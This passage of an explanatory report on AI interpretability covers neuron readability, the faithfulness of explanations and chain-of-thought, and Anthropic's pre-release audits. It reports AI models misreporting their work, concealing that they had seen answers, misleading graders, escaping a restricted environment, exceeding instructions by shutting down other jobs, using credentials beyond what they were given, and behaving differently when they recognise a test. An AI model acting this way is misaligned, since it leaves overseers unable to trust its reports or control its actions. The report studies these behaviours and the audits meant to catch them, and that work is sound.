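The group also noticed that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that the model uses for every token. Counting that expert, the Goodfire test kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, though the group found that 12% would have been enough if Tigges and colleagues had ranked all the neurons together. The group's post, its first on the forum LessWrong, had no replies when it appeared in late November, so other researchers may yet find problems with it.

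For someone who has to explain a model, the rising number of neurons matters more than the falling share. At five seconds per description, a person would need about 400 hours to read descriptions of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 needs for one token. Most of those neurons probably have little to do with any one feature of the answer. The group credits earlier work at Transluce, a research organisation, with showing that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful. Explaining one behaviour may therefore take far fewer neurons than keeping all of the model's predictions intact.

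### Why 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Cammarata's essay drew a lot of praise, and one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. But Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought it would mislead the public about the state of the field. He estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but, according to *Media Monitor*, did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability.

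Hilton's figure is about 9,000 times smaller than Cammarata's, but the two figures refer to different things. Cammarata counts neuron poles whose main job someone can name. Hilton estimates how much of a model's workings people understand, including how the neurons produce behaviour together. Nobody has an agreed unit for measuring that, so his 0.01% is best taken as an expert's judgement that people understand very little.

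Samuel knew what each of the 38 terms in his checkers program measured, so by Cammarata's standard the program was 100% readable, yet he did not understand it well enough to foresee how it would play. A large language model has far more parts to combine. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 needs for a token form about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs presumably don't matter, but researchers still have to find out which ones do.

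Cammarata's results would make it much easier to split a network into components and describe each one, which are the first two of the four steps that Ameisen and colleagues set out. Hilton's objection applies most strongly to the third step, working out how the components interact. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from July, found that current methods typically explain only a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons. Cammarata says that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, and that some people have taken his claims too far.

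Some evidence on combinations of neurons is encouraging. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so facts may be hard to read from single neurons. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers may not need a new dictionary for each layer. Recalling a fact is one of the simpler things a model does, though, and it is unclear whether these findings will hold for an agent's decision to ignore an instruction.

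### Predicting behaviour from the named parts

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire texts, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field's original aims included finding new safety problems and perhaps anticipating those of future models. Describing a neuron well on known text isn't enough to meet these aims, because people have to be able to predict new behavior from the parts of the model they have named.

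Researchers could test this by adapting the contest between studying a model's components and testing only its behaviour. They would finalise the neuron descriptions first, then choose prompts unlike the text used to write those descriptions, including some that trigger a hidden behaviour. For each prompt, one judge would predict what the model does using only the descriptions and strengths of the most influential neurons in the early and middle layers. A second judge would make the prediction from the prompt alone, and a third would use both. The second judge is essential because a clever reader can often guess a model's answer from the prompt. If the third judge did no better than the second, the descriptions would have added nothing.

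The judges should also predict what happens when researchers switch off particular neurons, since they could guess the model's answer correctly even if the named neurons didn't produce it. Success in a large model, including on the hidden behaviour, would suggest that with enough work people could fully understand a model before its release. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the descriptions might be poor or the judges might not be clever enough to combine them.

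Nobody has run quite this test on a leading model, and outsiders can't, because developers keep the weights private. The closest results come from Shone and Dunlap, who used neurons for safety work on open models. They chose each neuron by what made it fire and what it added to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing a model's neurons before and after further training also helped an auditor find behaviours that the researchers had hidden in it.

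Their most telling result concerns "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and studying the neurons helped show how. A developer who only asked such a model questions could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

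## Whether an explanation is true of the model

A quick explanation shortens the understanding delay only if it is faithful, meaning it describes the process that produced the behaviour. A plausible but false explanation can be worse than none, because people who think they know the cause stop looking for it. After the first Comet crash, investigators thought fire was the most likely cause, so engineers protected the aircraft against fire and the airline flew it again.

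Researchers have to test explanations of a neural network indirectly, because they don't have the true explanation to compare them with. They can change something inside the model and watch how it behaves, use the explanation to predict the model's behaviour in new cases, compare the results of independent methods, or check whether a method finds a trait that they planted themselves.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

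The quickest way to get an explanation is to ask the model. In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers asked the model to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

The attribution graph for the same conversation suggests that Haiku instead used two routes in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other found the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leading to one for sums ending in 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate only has to be right to within 5. The one nearest to 92 is 95. No step in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1.

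The researchers think Haiku learned to add and to explain addition by separate processes. It learned to explain sums by imitating the many explanations people wrote in its training text, so its explanation need not match its calculation.

Both accounts lead to 95, so Haiku's correct answers can't show which is true, but its mistakes might. A person who forgets to carry gets 85. A rough estimate that is too high could lead to 105, which would be strange for someone using the schoolbook method.

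### Testing the two routes

Changing the model gives better evidence. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text without a plus sign, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Haiku predicts the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction became 1998. This would be hard to explain if the feature merely accompanied the sum.

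An experiment like this shows that a feature can influence the output, but not that the model normally depends on it. In another part of the study, the researchers had to turn up the synonym features to about four times their natural strength before Haiku gave a synonym of a word instead of its opposite. Turning features up that far may put the model into a state it never reaches by itself.

A failed intervention can mislead too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" by pushing an activation in that direction. Replacing the activation outright had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku. The plan in Opus may be spread over several tokens or layers, in which case changing one activation would miss most of it.

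Other research partly checks the account of Haiku's arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them by a method much like the rotation in the tiny network for addition modulo 113. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a module that solves several small sums in parallel, each on its own circle. For 36 + 59, the circle of ten gives 6 + 9 = 15, which wraps around to 5. The circle of five gives 1 + 4 = 5, which wraps around to 0, and the circle of two gives 0 + 1 = 1. These results fit 95, but they fit 85 too, so a model also needs some measure of the sum's size.

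Haiku's two routes look like a coarser description of a similar process. This agreement is encouraging, but the studies covered different models, and methods can agree because they miss the same things. For example, two methods that read activations at only one layer will both miss whatever happens elsewhere.

### Predicting what a change will do

A true explanation should help people predict new cases. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on odd behaviour they found in models' responses to real users. For instance, Gemma 3, an open model from Google, misread a short piece of code, writing that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9 when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The researchers suspected that the names of the two inputs, "max" and "min", had caused the error. If so, renaming them "a" and "b" should remove it. Gemma made the error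 in 26 of 30 responses before the change and 1 of 30 after.

Karvonen and colleagues then collected 1,294 proposed changes of this kind for Gemma and asked Claude Opus 4.8 which ones would alter the behaviour. Opus always saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also consult a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved its predictions. Their outputs almost always mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

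This is a serious negative result for anyone who hopes to shorten the delay by reading activations, but it has limits. Opus could read the model's internals but not change them, and nobody knows how well a perfect predictor would have done. The researchers also chose behaviours that people can explain by editing the prompt, at a cost of one or two dollars per investigation. The tools matter most where no such edit exists, such as when someone suspects that a model has recognised a test without saying so. Still, if a tool fails on questions with known answers, people have little reason to trust it on questions without them.

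Good predictions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Someone who wrongly believed that Haiku adds by carrying the 1 would still correctly predict its answer to most sums.

### Finding what researchers have hidden

When researchers plant a trait in a model, they know the correct explanation for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the models that score answers during training, and to conceal this. It had learned about the flaws from invented documents describing a study at Oxford. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify this root cause without seeing any training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible, and sparse autoencoders did not help.

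Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model revealed some of the individual flaws, but not the general idea that the model was exploiting them. Someone who had looked only at that layer would have had a true but much less useful explanation.

Planted traits may also be unusually easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a short burst of extra training leaves content in the activations that is unrelated to the conversation. For example, researchers can find the word a model was trained to keep secret by looking for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the text. Natural behaviour usually has an ordinary cause that doesn't stand out, such as the name of an input. Success on a planted trait is therefore good evidence that a method can find something real, but weak evidence of how often it will find traits that nobody planted.

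### What written reasoning leaves out

Haiku explained its sum only after doing it. A model writes a chain of thought before answering and can use it to reach the answer, so the chain may be part of the process as well as a description of it.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be false. In a 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku couldn't calculate the cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, the value it needed to reach 4. When the researchers suggested other answers, its reasoning arrived at those instead. On a problem with the square root of 64, which it could calculate, it always wrote 8.

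In larger experiments, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

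Young tried similar hints on 12 models with public weights. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged hints from unauthorised access to the answer key most often (79.4%), which is better for someone watching for rule-breaking than the reverse would be. They acknowledged the hint least often when it was that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%).

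Young's hints were more explicit than the earlier ones, and DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% with them, so the higher rates don't show that models have become more honest. The rates also depend on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same responses and got 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. One model ranked first by one method and seventh by another.

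Researchers also disagree about what it means when an explanation leaves out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such an explanation may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any explanation in words has to leave out most of a network's calculation. They sampled many responses to each hinted question. For one small model, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor was close to 90%. Taking more samples made little difference for hints hidden in the question's formatting.

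The distinction is a good one. Haiku's story about carrying is false, whereas a model that leaves out the professor may have written nothing false. But it is little comfort to people who monitor models. If every response has the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one in 16 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A person who monitors an agent usually has only one response to read, and 87% of the time it would not mention the hint.

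Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, came closer to the conditions in which agents work. They gave 15 models clues about a person's preferences, such as political leanings, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. The clues came either in the user's message or through a tool that returned, for example, the person's emails. The share of answers that follow the preference without recording the decision is

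unrecorded share = share that follow × (1 − share of those that record it)

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those record the decision, the unrecorded share is 20% of all answers. For every model, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the clue came through a tool. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. This is a bad sign for overseeing agents, which get much of their information through tools.

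*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research which found that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform the task. Haiku can add two-digit numbers without writing anything down, so it can get the sum right even if its account of how it did so is false. An agent that has to keep track of forty intermediate results may have to write them down correctly. This safeguard becomes weaker if models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

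Developers could also train models to explain themselves better. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and the models improved considerably, even on kinds of questions they had not trained on. But a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as well. The models seem to have learned facts about their behaviour that an outside observer could also have learned, and they showed no sign of special access to their own workings.

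### True themes and invented details

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations directly, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes, but many of the statements in its descriptions are false. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied one to text about Korean historical records, it got the subject right but named a source that the text did not mention. As in this case, the false claims were usually related to the text.

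The training may help explain the false claims, because a description that names the wrong book on the right subject may still be enough to rebuild the activation fairly closely. The share of such claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, so more of the same training is unlikely to get rid of them.

The researchers read for themes and also check specific claims against the text. They give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because those were true more often. They also deleted one claim at a time to see how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones on average, but the results were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

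These checks all used claims about the text, which anyone can verify. The claims that matter most are about what the model is thinking. They might be wrong more or less often, and researchers need a second method to check them. In one test, they gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer itself, and an attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active on the original problem and outweighed the feature for the tool's result.

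The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that Opus had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. They may be right, but this is a lot to infer from the timing of a few words in descriptions that are often wrong about details.

Karvonen and colleagues question how much the autoencoder added in this case. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In all 20 attempts, the models' first three guesses included the cause the autoencoder had suggested. People may therefore mainly need help deciding which of several obvious explanations is true.

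### Heat maps, LIME and SHAP

Researchers had met convincing but unfaithful explanations before. In the 2010s they often explained image classifiers with heat maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most. A simple kind measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a model with two inputs,

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

these sensitivities are the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. A network with different weights should therefore produce a different map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed testing this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer.

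The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that maps from one popular method, guided backpropagation, stayed similar even when the whole network had changed. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), a map from another method still shows the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers have been scrambled. People may find such a map convincing because it picks out the bird, but a program that traced edges and ignored the network would do that too.

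Methods that multiply the network's sensitivity to each pixel by that pixel's brightness can show the shape of the input even if the network has learned nothing. A black pixel has a brightness of zero, so its product is zero whatever the weights are, and a white 3 on a black background stays visible.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defended some of the maps. In its version of the test, each picture contained several objects, only one of which determined the right label, and guided backpropagation passed. The paper still accepted that a map which doesn't depend on the model can't explain it.

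Other methods approximate a model near a single case. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple weighted sum to them. Its best-known success was showing that a classifier used snow to identify wolves. The researchers had deliberately chosen training pictures that would produce this fault. Of 27 people, 12 suspected that the classifier was using snow before they saw LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterwards.

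SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides a prediction among its inputs. Suppose a model's average estimate of a patient's risk is 20%. Including the patient's age raises the estimate to 30%, including the fact that the patient smokes raises it to 40%, and including both raises it to 60%. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so SHAP gives it the average, 15. Smoking gets 25. The shares add up to the full 40 points, but they don't show that age and smoking together add more than the 30 points they add separately.

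The explanation methods LIME and SHAP depend on how a model treats artificial inputs, which it can treat differently from real ones. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built a classifier that discriminated by race on real cases but used a harmless factor on the artificial ones. The explanations often attributed its decisions to the harmless factor. Developers now face the same problem with models that behave better when they detect a test.

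### Models that are simple from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation instead of the model. When an explanation matches in 90% of cases, people can't tell whether to trust it in the next one.

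Rudin also denied that simpler models generally have to be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age. Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would offend again. Her group had found a simple rule that was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. The rule predicted a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

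London, who defended opaque but well-tested models in the same year, would reply that insisting on a simple model can lead to deaths when the opaque one really is more accurate. Others have doubted that simple models are as easy to understand as they look. Zachary Lipton had already pointed out that a weighted sum of thousands of inputs may be no more readable than a small neural network. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), people who could see the workings of a simple model that predicted apartment prices were worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information.

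Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions like the one about pneumonia patients, where a readable model exposed a dangerous pattern. It helps little with language models, because nobody knows how to write a short list of rules for holding a conversation or repairing software. Her claim that every explanation must be wrong somewhere applies best to methods like LIME, which imitate a model's outputs. An explanation of a mechanism can be right about one part of a model without being able to replace the whole model.

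### When the explanation is simpler than the process

People routinely understand things through explanations that are not strictly true. The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives the example of the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. No real gas is like that, but someone who knows the law understands how pressure depends on temperature and volume. For most purposes they don't need to know the path of any molecule, but they should know that the law fails when a gas is close to becoming a liquid.

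Similarly, someone who knows about Haiku's two routes can be said to understand why it answered 95. They could predict the effect of replacing the feature for the last digit, or explain how an answer might be wrong by exactly ten. But they would not understand how Haiku moves the digits from one token to another. Someone who believed the equally simple story about carrying would be wrong about the effects of changing the model. How much a person understands therefore depends on which questions about such changes they can answer correctly using the explanation. As a further practical standard, Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to carry out the action an explanation recommends and show that it works.

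People often don't know when an explanation of a neural network fails, as they do with the gas law. An attribution graph gives some indication, because its error nodes show where its explanation is incomplete. A fluent paragraph from a model or an autoencoder reads the same whether it is true or false, so people have to test it to find where it fails.

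## What examinations before release have found and missed

An explanation is most useful in the weeks before a model's release, when the developer can still retrain the model or hold it back. In a pre-release audit, the developer searches a new model for unwanted behaviour and tries to find its cause. If audits work, people can meet Wiener's condition without understanding the whole network. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed accounts of its audits in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic is examining its own products, but it also reports some of its failures.

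### What an audit consists of

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected customers in April 2026, took many hundreds of hours of expert time. Much of it consisted of conversations between models. Staff wrote most of the roughly 1,150 scenarios, which ranged from routine requests to attempts at fraud. In each one, an investigator model played the user, set up the tools and tried to bring out bad behaviour. It could rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scored the results on several dozen scales. Two investigator models each worked through all the scenarios, which made about 2,300 sessions. In some sessions, Mythos Preview had real tools on an isolated computer, occasionally with copies of Anthropic's own code.

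People also read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, reviewed training data, and collected reports from colleagues already using the model. Outside testers tried early versions.

Researchers mostly turn to the model's internals after these tests have produced something odd. For example, the automated audit of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output. Researchers read the activations only after that, in the case where the rigged tool had returned 492 and the model reported 491. They also use the internals to check whether the model recognised a test, and to scan training transcripts too numerous to read.

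### Russian replies to English prompts

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a natural language autoencoder to one of these conversations. The autoencoder's descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the reply began, as though the user were really a Russian speaker. The prompt contained the word "vodka", but the mentions of Russian started before that word, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed it to "champagne". They found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a different language.

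This fixation made the researchers suspect a fault in the training data. If someone had translated a Russian prompt into English and left the response in Russian, the model would have learned to detect signs of a user's "real" language. They later found training examples of this kind. That is good evidence for the explanation because it doesn't depend on the autoencoder. It also points to a cause that a developer can remove. Retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger test.

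The autoencoder helped explain the Russian replies, but people had noticed them without it. It was more useful for detection in a case from the training of Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a programming task without macros, a kind of shorthand for longer code. It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying that it had not. The autoencoder's descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. The model's written reasoning didn't mention any such trick, so a person reading that reasoning might have taken the line for a mistake.

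### An accident and a cover-up

In another case, an early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that answer without disclosing how it had found it, and widened the margin of error to avoid looking suspicious.

Anthropic's researchers found no worrying features active while the model wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. This suggests that the model saw the answer by accident and then knowingly covered it up. Whether the model found the answer by accident or on purpose matters to someone deciding what to retrain, and the search looks the same in both cases. The cover-up was easier to discover because the model wrote out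 its reasons for choosing a margin that would look plausible.

Other findings from this audit show that a feature's name can be misleading. In one session the model lacked a credential it needed and searched for one in the memory of a running program. A feature named for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Moderately strengthening this feature made the search less likely, because the model more often refused to go on. Weakening it also reduced the searching, apparently because the model no longer considered it and used ordinary means instead. An auditor who saw only that the feature was active couldn't have told whether it made the search more or less likely.

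The researchers had more trouble finding root causes. They could not attribute the changes from training to particular features, partly because a feature's effects often changed during training. In some cases they did better by searching the training data for key phrases from the bad behaviour, which requires no knowledge of the network.

### Tests that the model recognises

In about 13% of Anthropic's automated test conversations in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, it misbehaved more.

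Opus 4.6 rarely said that it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked in its activations for signs that it recognized a test. They used 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of ability. They picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and had an autoencoder describe the activation at each. Another model flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, including seven on which Opus 4.6 had never mentioned a test.

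For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work at Anthropic. Both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor, but 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation at 6% might therefore not differ from ordinary work. The rule that one description is enough also magnifies small errors. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, the share of transcripts flagged for no good reason would be

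1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

Better evidence comes from experiments that made the tests more or less recognisable. The researchers had prompts rewritten to sound more natural, so that a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 rewritten evaluations, though some of the differences were within the noise. On six evaluations, the researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test, and the measure rose or fell as expected each time. The measure therefore seems to track something real, but it is better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often the model suspects a test.

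The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the model said it suspected a test more often than the autoencoder detected that suspicion. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response that runs to thousands, but even at tokens right next to the model's remark, the descriptions did not mention a test.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported signs that the model was aware of being tested in 7.6% of its turns in the automated audit, most of them unspoken, and rated another 9.4% of turns ambiguous. The unspoken signs appeared in about 29% of the audit's conversations. In real coding sessions, they appeared in 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. The gap suggests that the audit seemed different from real work to the model, but the comparison is not quite fair because the audit's scenarios were far more dramatic.

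Anthropic then suppressed the recognition in an early version of the model. As a control, it also suppressed irrelevant directions, such as one representing the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. Misbehaviour rose moderately when the recognition was suppressed, mainly because the model helped users with more harmful requests. Deception hardly changed. The model still misbehaved less overall than Opus 4.6 did without suppression.

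These results are fairly reassuring about Mythos Preview, but they depend on a method that nobody has validated for this purpose. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that it has no direct evidence that suppression would reliably expose misbehaviour that a model shows only in realistic situations. It also did not use suppression in its most realistic sessions, which involved real tools. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, showed significant rates of awareness of being tested and did not always say so. In August it listed the possibility that such awareness is more common than it believes.

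### Audits with a known answer

Nobody knows how many problems an audit of a real model has missed, but audits of models with planted faults give some idea.

The best-known exercise, from 2025, used the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that secretly exploits flaws in scoring models. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had trained it on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them. Four teams that knew nothing of this had three days to find out what was wrong. Three succeeded. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and used sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of the data. The fourth team failed. Like most outsiders, it could only converse with the model.

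Researchers have since handed much of this work to automated agents. Anthropic summarises the later exercises, which used different models and kinds of fault:

| Planted fault | Who examined the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in scoring models | Four teams of people | Three teams found it |
| Odd behaviours set by instructions | Automated agents | Found in 7 of 10 models |
| Subtle misalignment from realistic training | Automated audit, then a brief human review | All 4 models scored worse than normal ones |
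| Undermining Anthropic | A person with an automated agent | Found in 3 of 3 models |
| Bugs in code, after repeated use of one memory file | Anthropic's audit process | Missed |

The test with saboteurs, published in January 2026, also included two harmless models, and the auditor correctly cleared both. Controls like these are important because an auditor who suspects every model will never miss a bad one. The test was small, though, and someone who tossed a coin for each of the five models would get them all right once in 32 attempts. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they did.

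The exercise with realistic training had the opposite difficulty. The human reviewers found highly concerning deception in all four misaligned models, but they also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in the four comparison models. Anthropic attributes this to how it trained the comparison models. The auditors could rank the models more easily than they could say which were acceptable.

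The model that escaped detection introduced bugs into code only after several sessions with the same external memory file. Its makers chose this behaviour because it would be hard for an audit to find, but they did not train the model to deny it. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use did detect the harmful behaviour. The company also notes that its staff did not use models at the time in a way that would have triggered it. That is somewhat reassuring, but a new tool could, within weeks, change how people use a model.

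### What came out only in use

Anthropic's staff could start using earlier models as soon as tests during training looked acceptable. The company first held Mythos Preview back from agentic work for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen checks. The team replayed a week of real prompts from coding agents, suppressed the model's recognition of tests, and had security specialists try to get it to steal its own weights. The team found no evidence of a coherent harmful goal and recommended going ahead.

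After the 24-hour check, a few dozen significant incidents occurred during internal use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an early version of the model escaped from a restricted environment and then described how it had done so on public websites. In another incident, the model was asked to end one evaluation job but shut down others as well. Anthropic acknowledged that the check had not caught the most concerning behaviour, and called the surprise "a concerning precedent".

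Anthropic changed the training several times in response and thinks the final version is much better. An audit that included real work inside the company therefore protected customers who received only that version. To protect Anthropic's own computers, the faults had to be found before staff used the model, but the first warning there was the model's action itself. A developer that relies on its own staff's use of a model to reveal faults accepts some harm to itself, and this trade-off gets worse as models get more access to the company's systems.

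Anthropic gives several reasons why the check failed. Investigator models cannot easily simulate very long sessions, and the worst behaviour was rare. Few people had access during the 24 hours, so they tried fewer kinds of work, and because time was short, they concentrated on blatant faults. Reading the model's internals would not easily have revealed what the check missed. The autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe writes about 500 tokens for every activation, which becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. For a long session, someone first has to guess which part is worth reading.

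Audits also did not predict the break-ins at real organisations reported in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), though they had found the underlying dispositions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which the company's system cards had already described.

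### Why an audit finds mainly what it looks for

The auditors did not create the situations in which the faults appeared, either for the saboteur with the memory file or in the incidents in internal use. Anthropic suggests measuring how widespread a model's misalignment is by the fraction of possible inputs that bring it out. With 1,150 independent scenarios, auditors would almost certainly encounter a fault that one input in 100 brings out, but they would have about an 89% chance of missing a fault that only one input in 10,000 brings out.

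More scenarios would help auditors find the second fault only if some of them involved using one memory file over several sessions. Anthropic therefore treats its audits as better evidence against misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour than against misalignment confined to rare situations, for which it relies more on internal use and monitoring.

The same limitation affects the search for causes. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated agents different parts of the training data for the Haiku model with the hidden objective. Agents that could search only the first stage of training did better than agents that could search all of it. The invented documents were in the first stage, but the agents with all the data did worse because they expected misalignment to come from the later stages and mostly searched there.

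Researchers also have to choose what to look for inside a model. To scan the training transcripts of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's team started with a list of concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, found the matching features, and reviewed transcripts in which these were unusually active. They added other features as they found them. This is a sensible way to search a huge number of transcripts, but the original list would not include a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought of.

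Testing a model on the known failures of earlier models can also bias an audit. Some of the scenarios used to test Mythos Preview continued real sessions in which earlier models had behaved badly. Anthropic notes that a new model could score better on these scenarios and still behave just as badly in other situations, but it doubts that this affected its results much.

Auditors sometimes find things they were not looking for. The autoencoder pointed to Russian, for example, though no one had asked about languages. Better investigators also help. When Anthropic used Mythos Preview itself as the investigator, it brought out surprising behaviour more effectively, and in more realistic scenarios, than older models had. If investigators improve as quickly as the models they examine, audits may at least not fall further behind.

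### METR's review

In August 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, partly because severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It supported the claim that such misalignment would have been noticed with four others, about earlier models, attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, the training of the current models, and the results of its audits. None of these four claims is stronger than "unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they would not all fail for the same reason, for example because a model had learned to behave well whenever people were checking.

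In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

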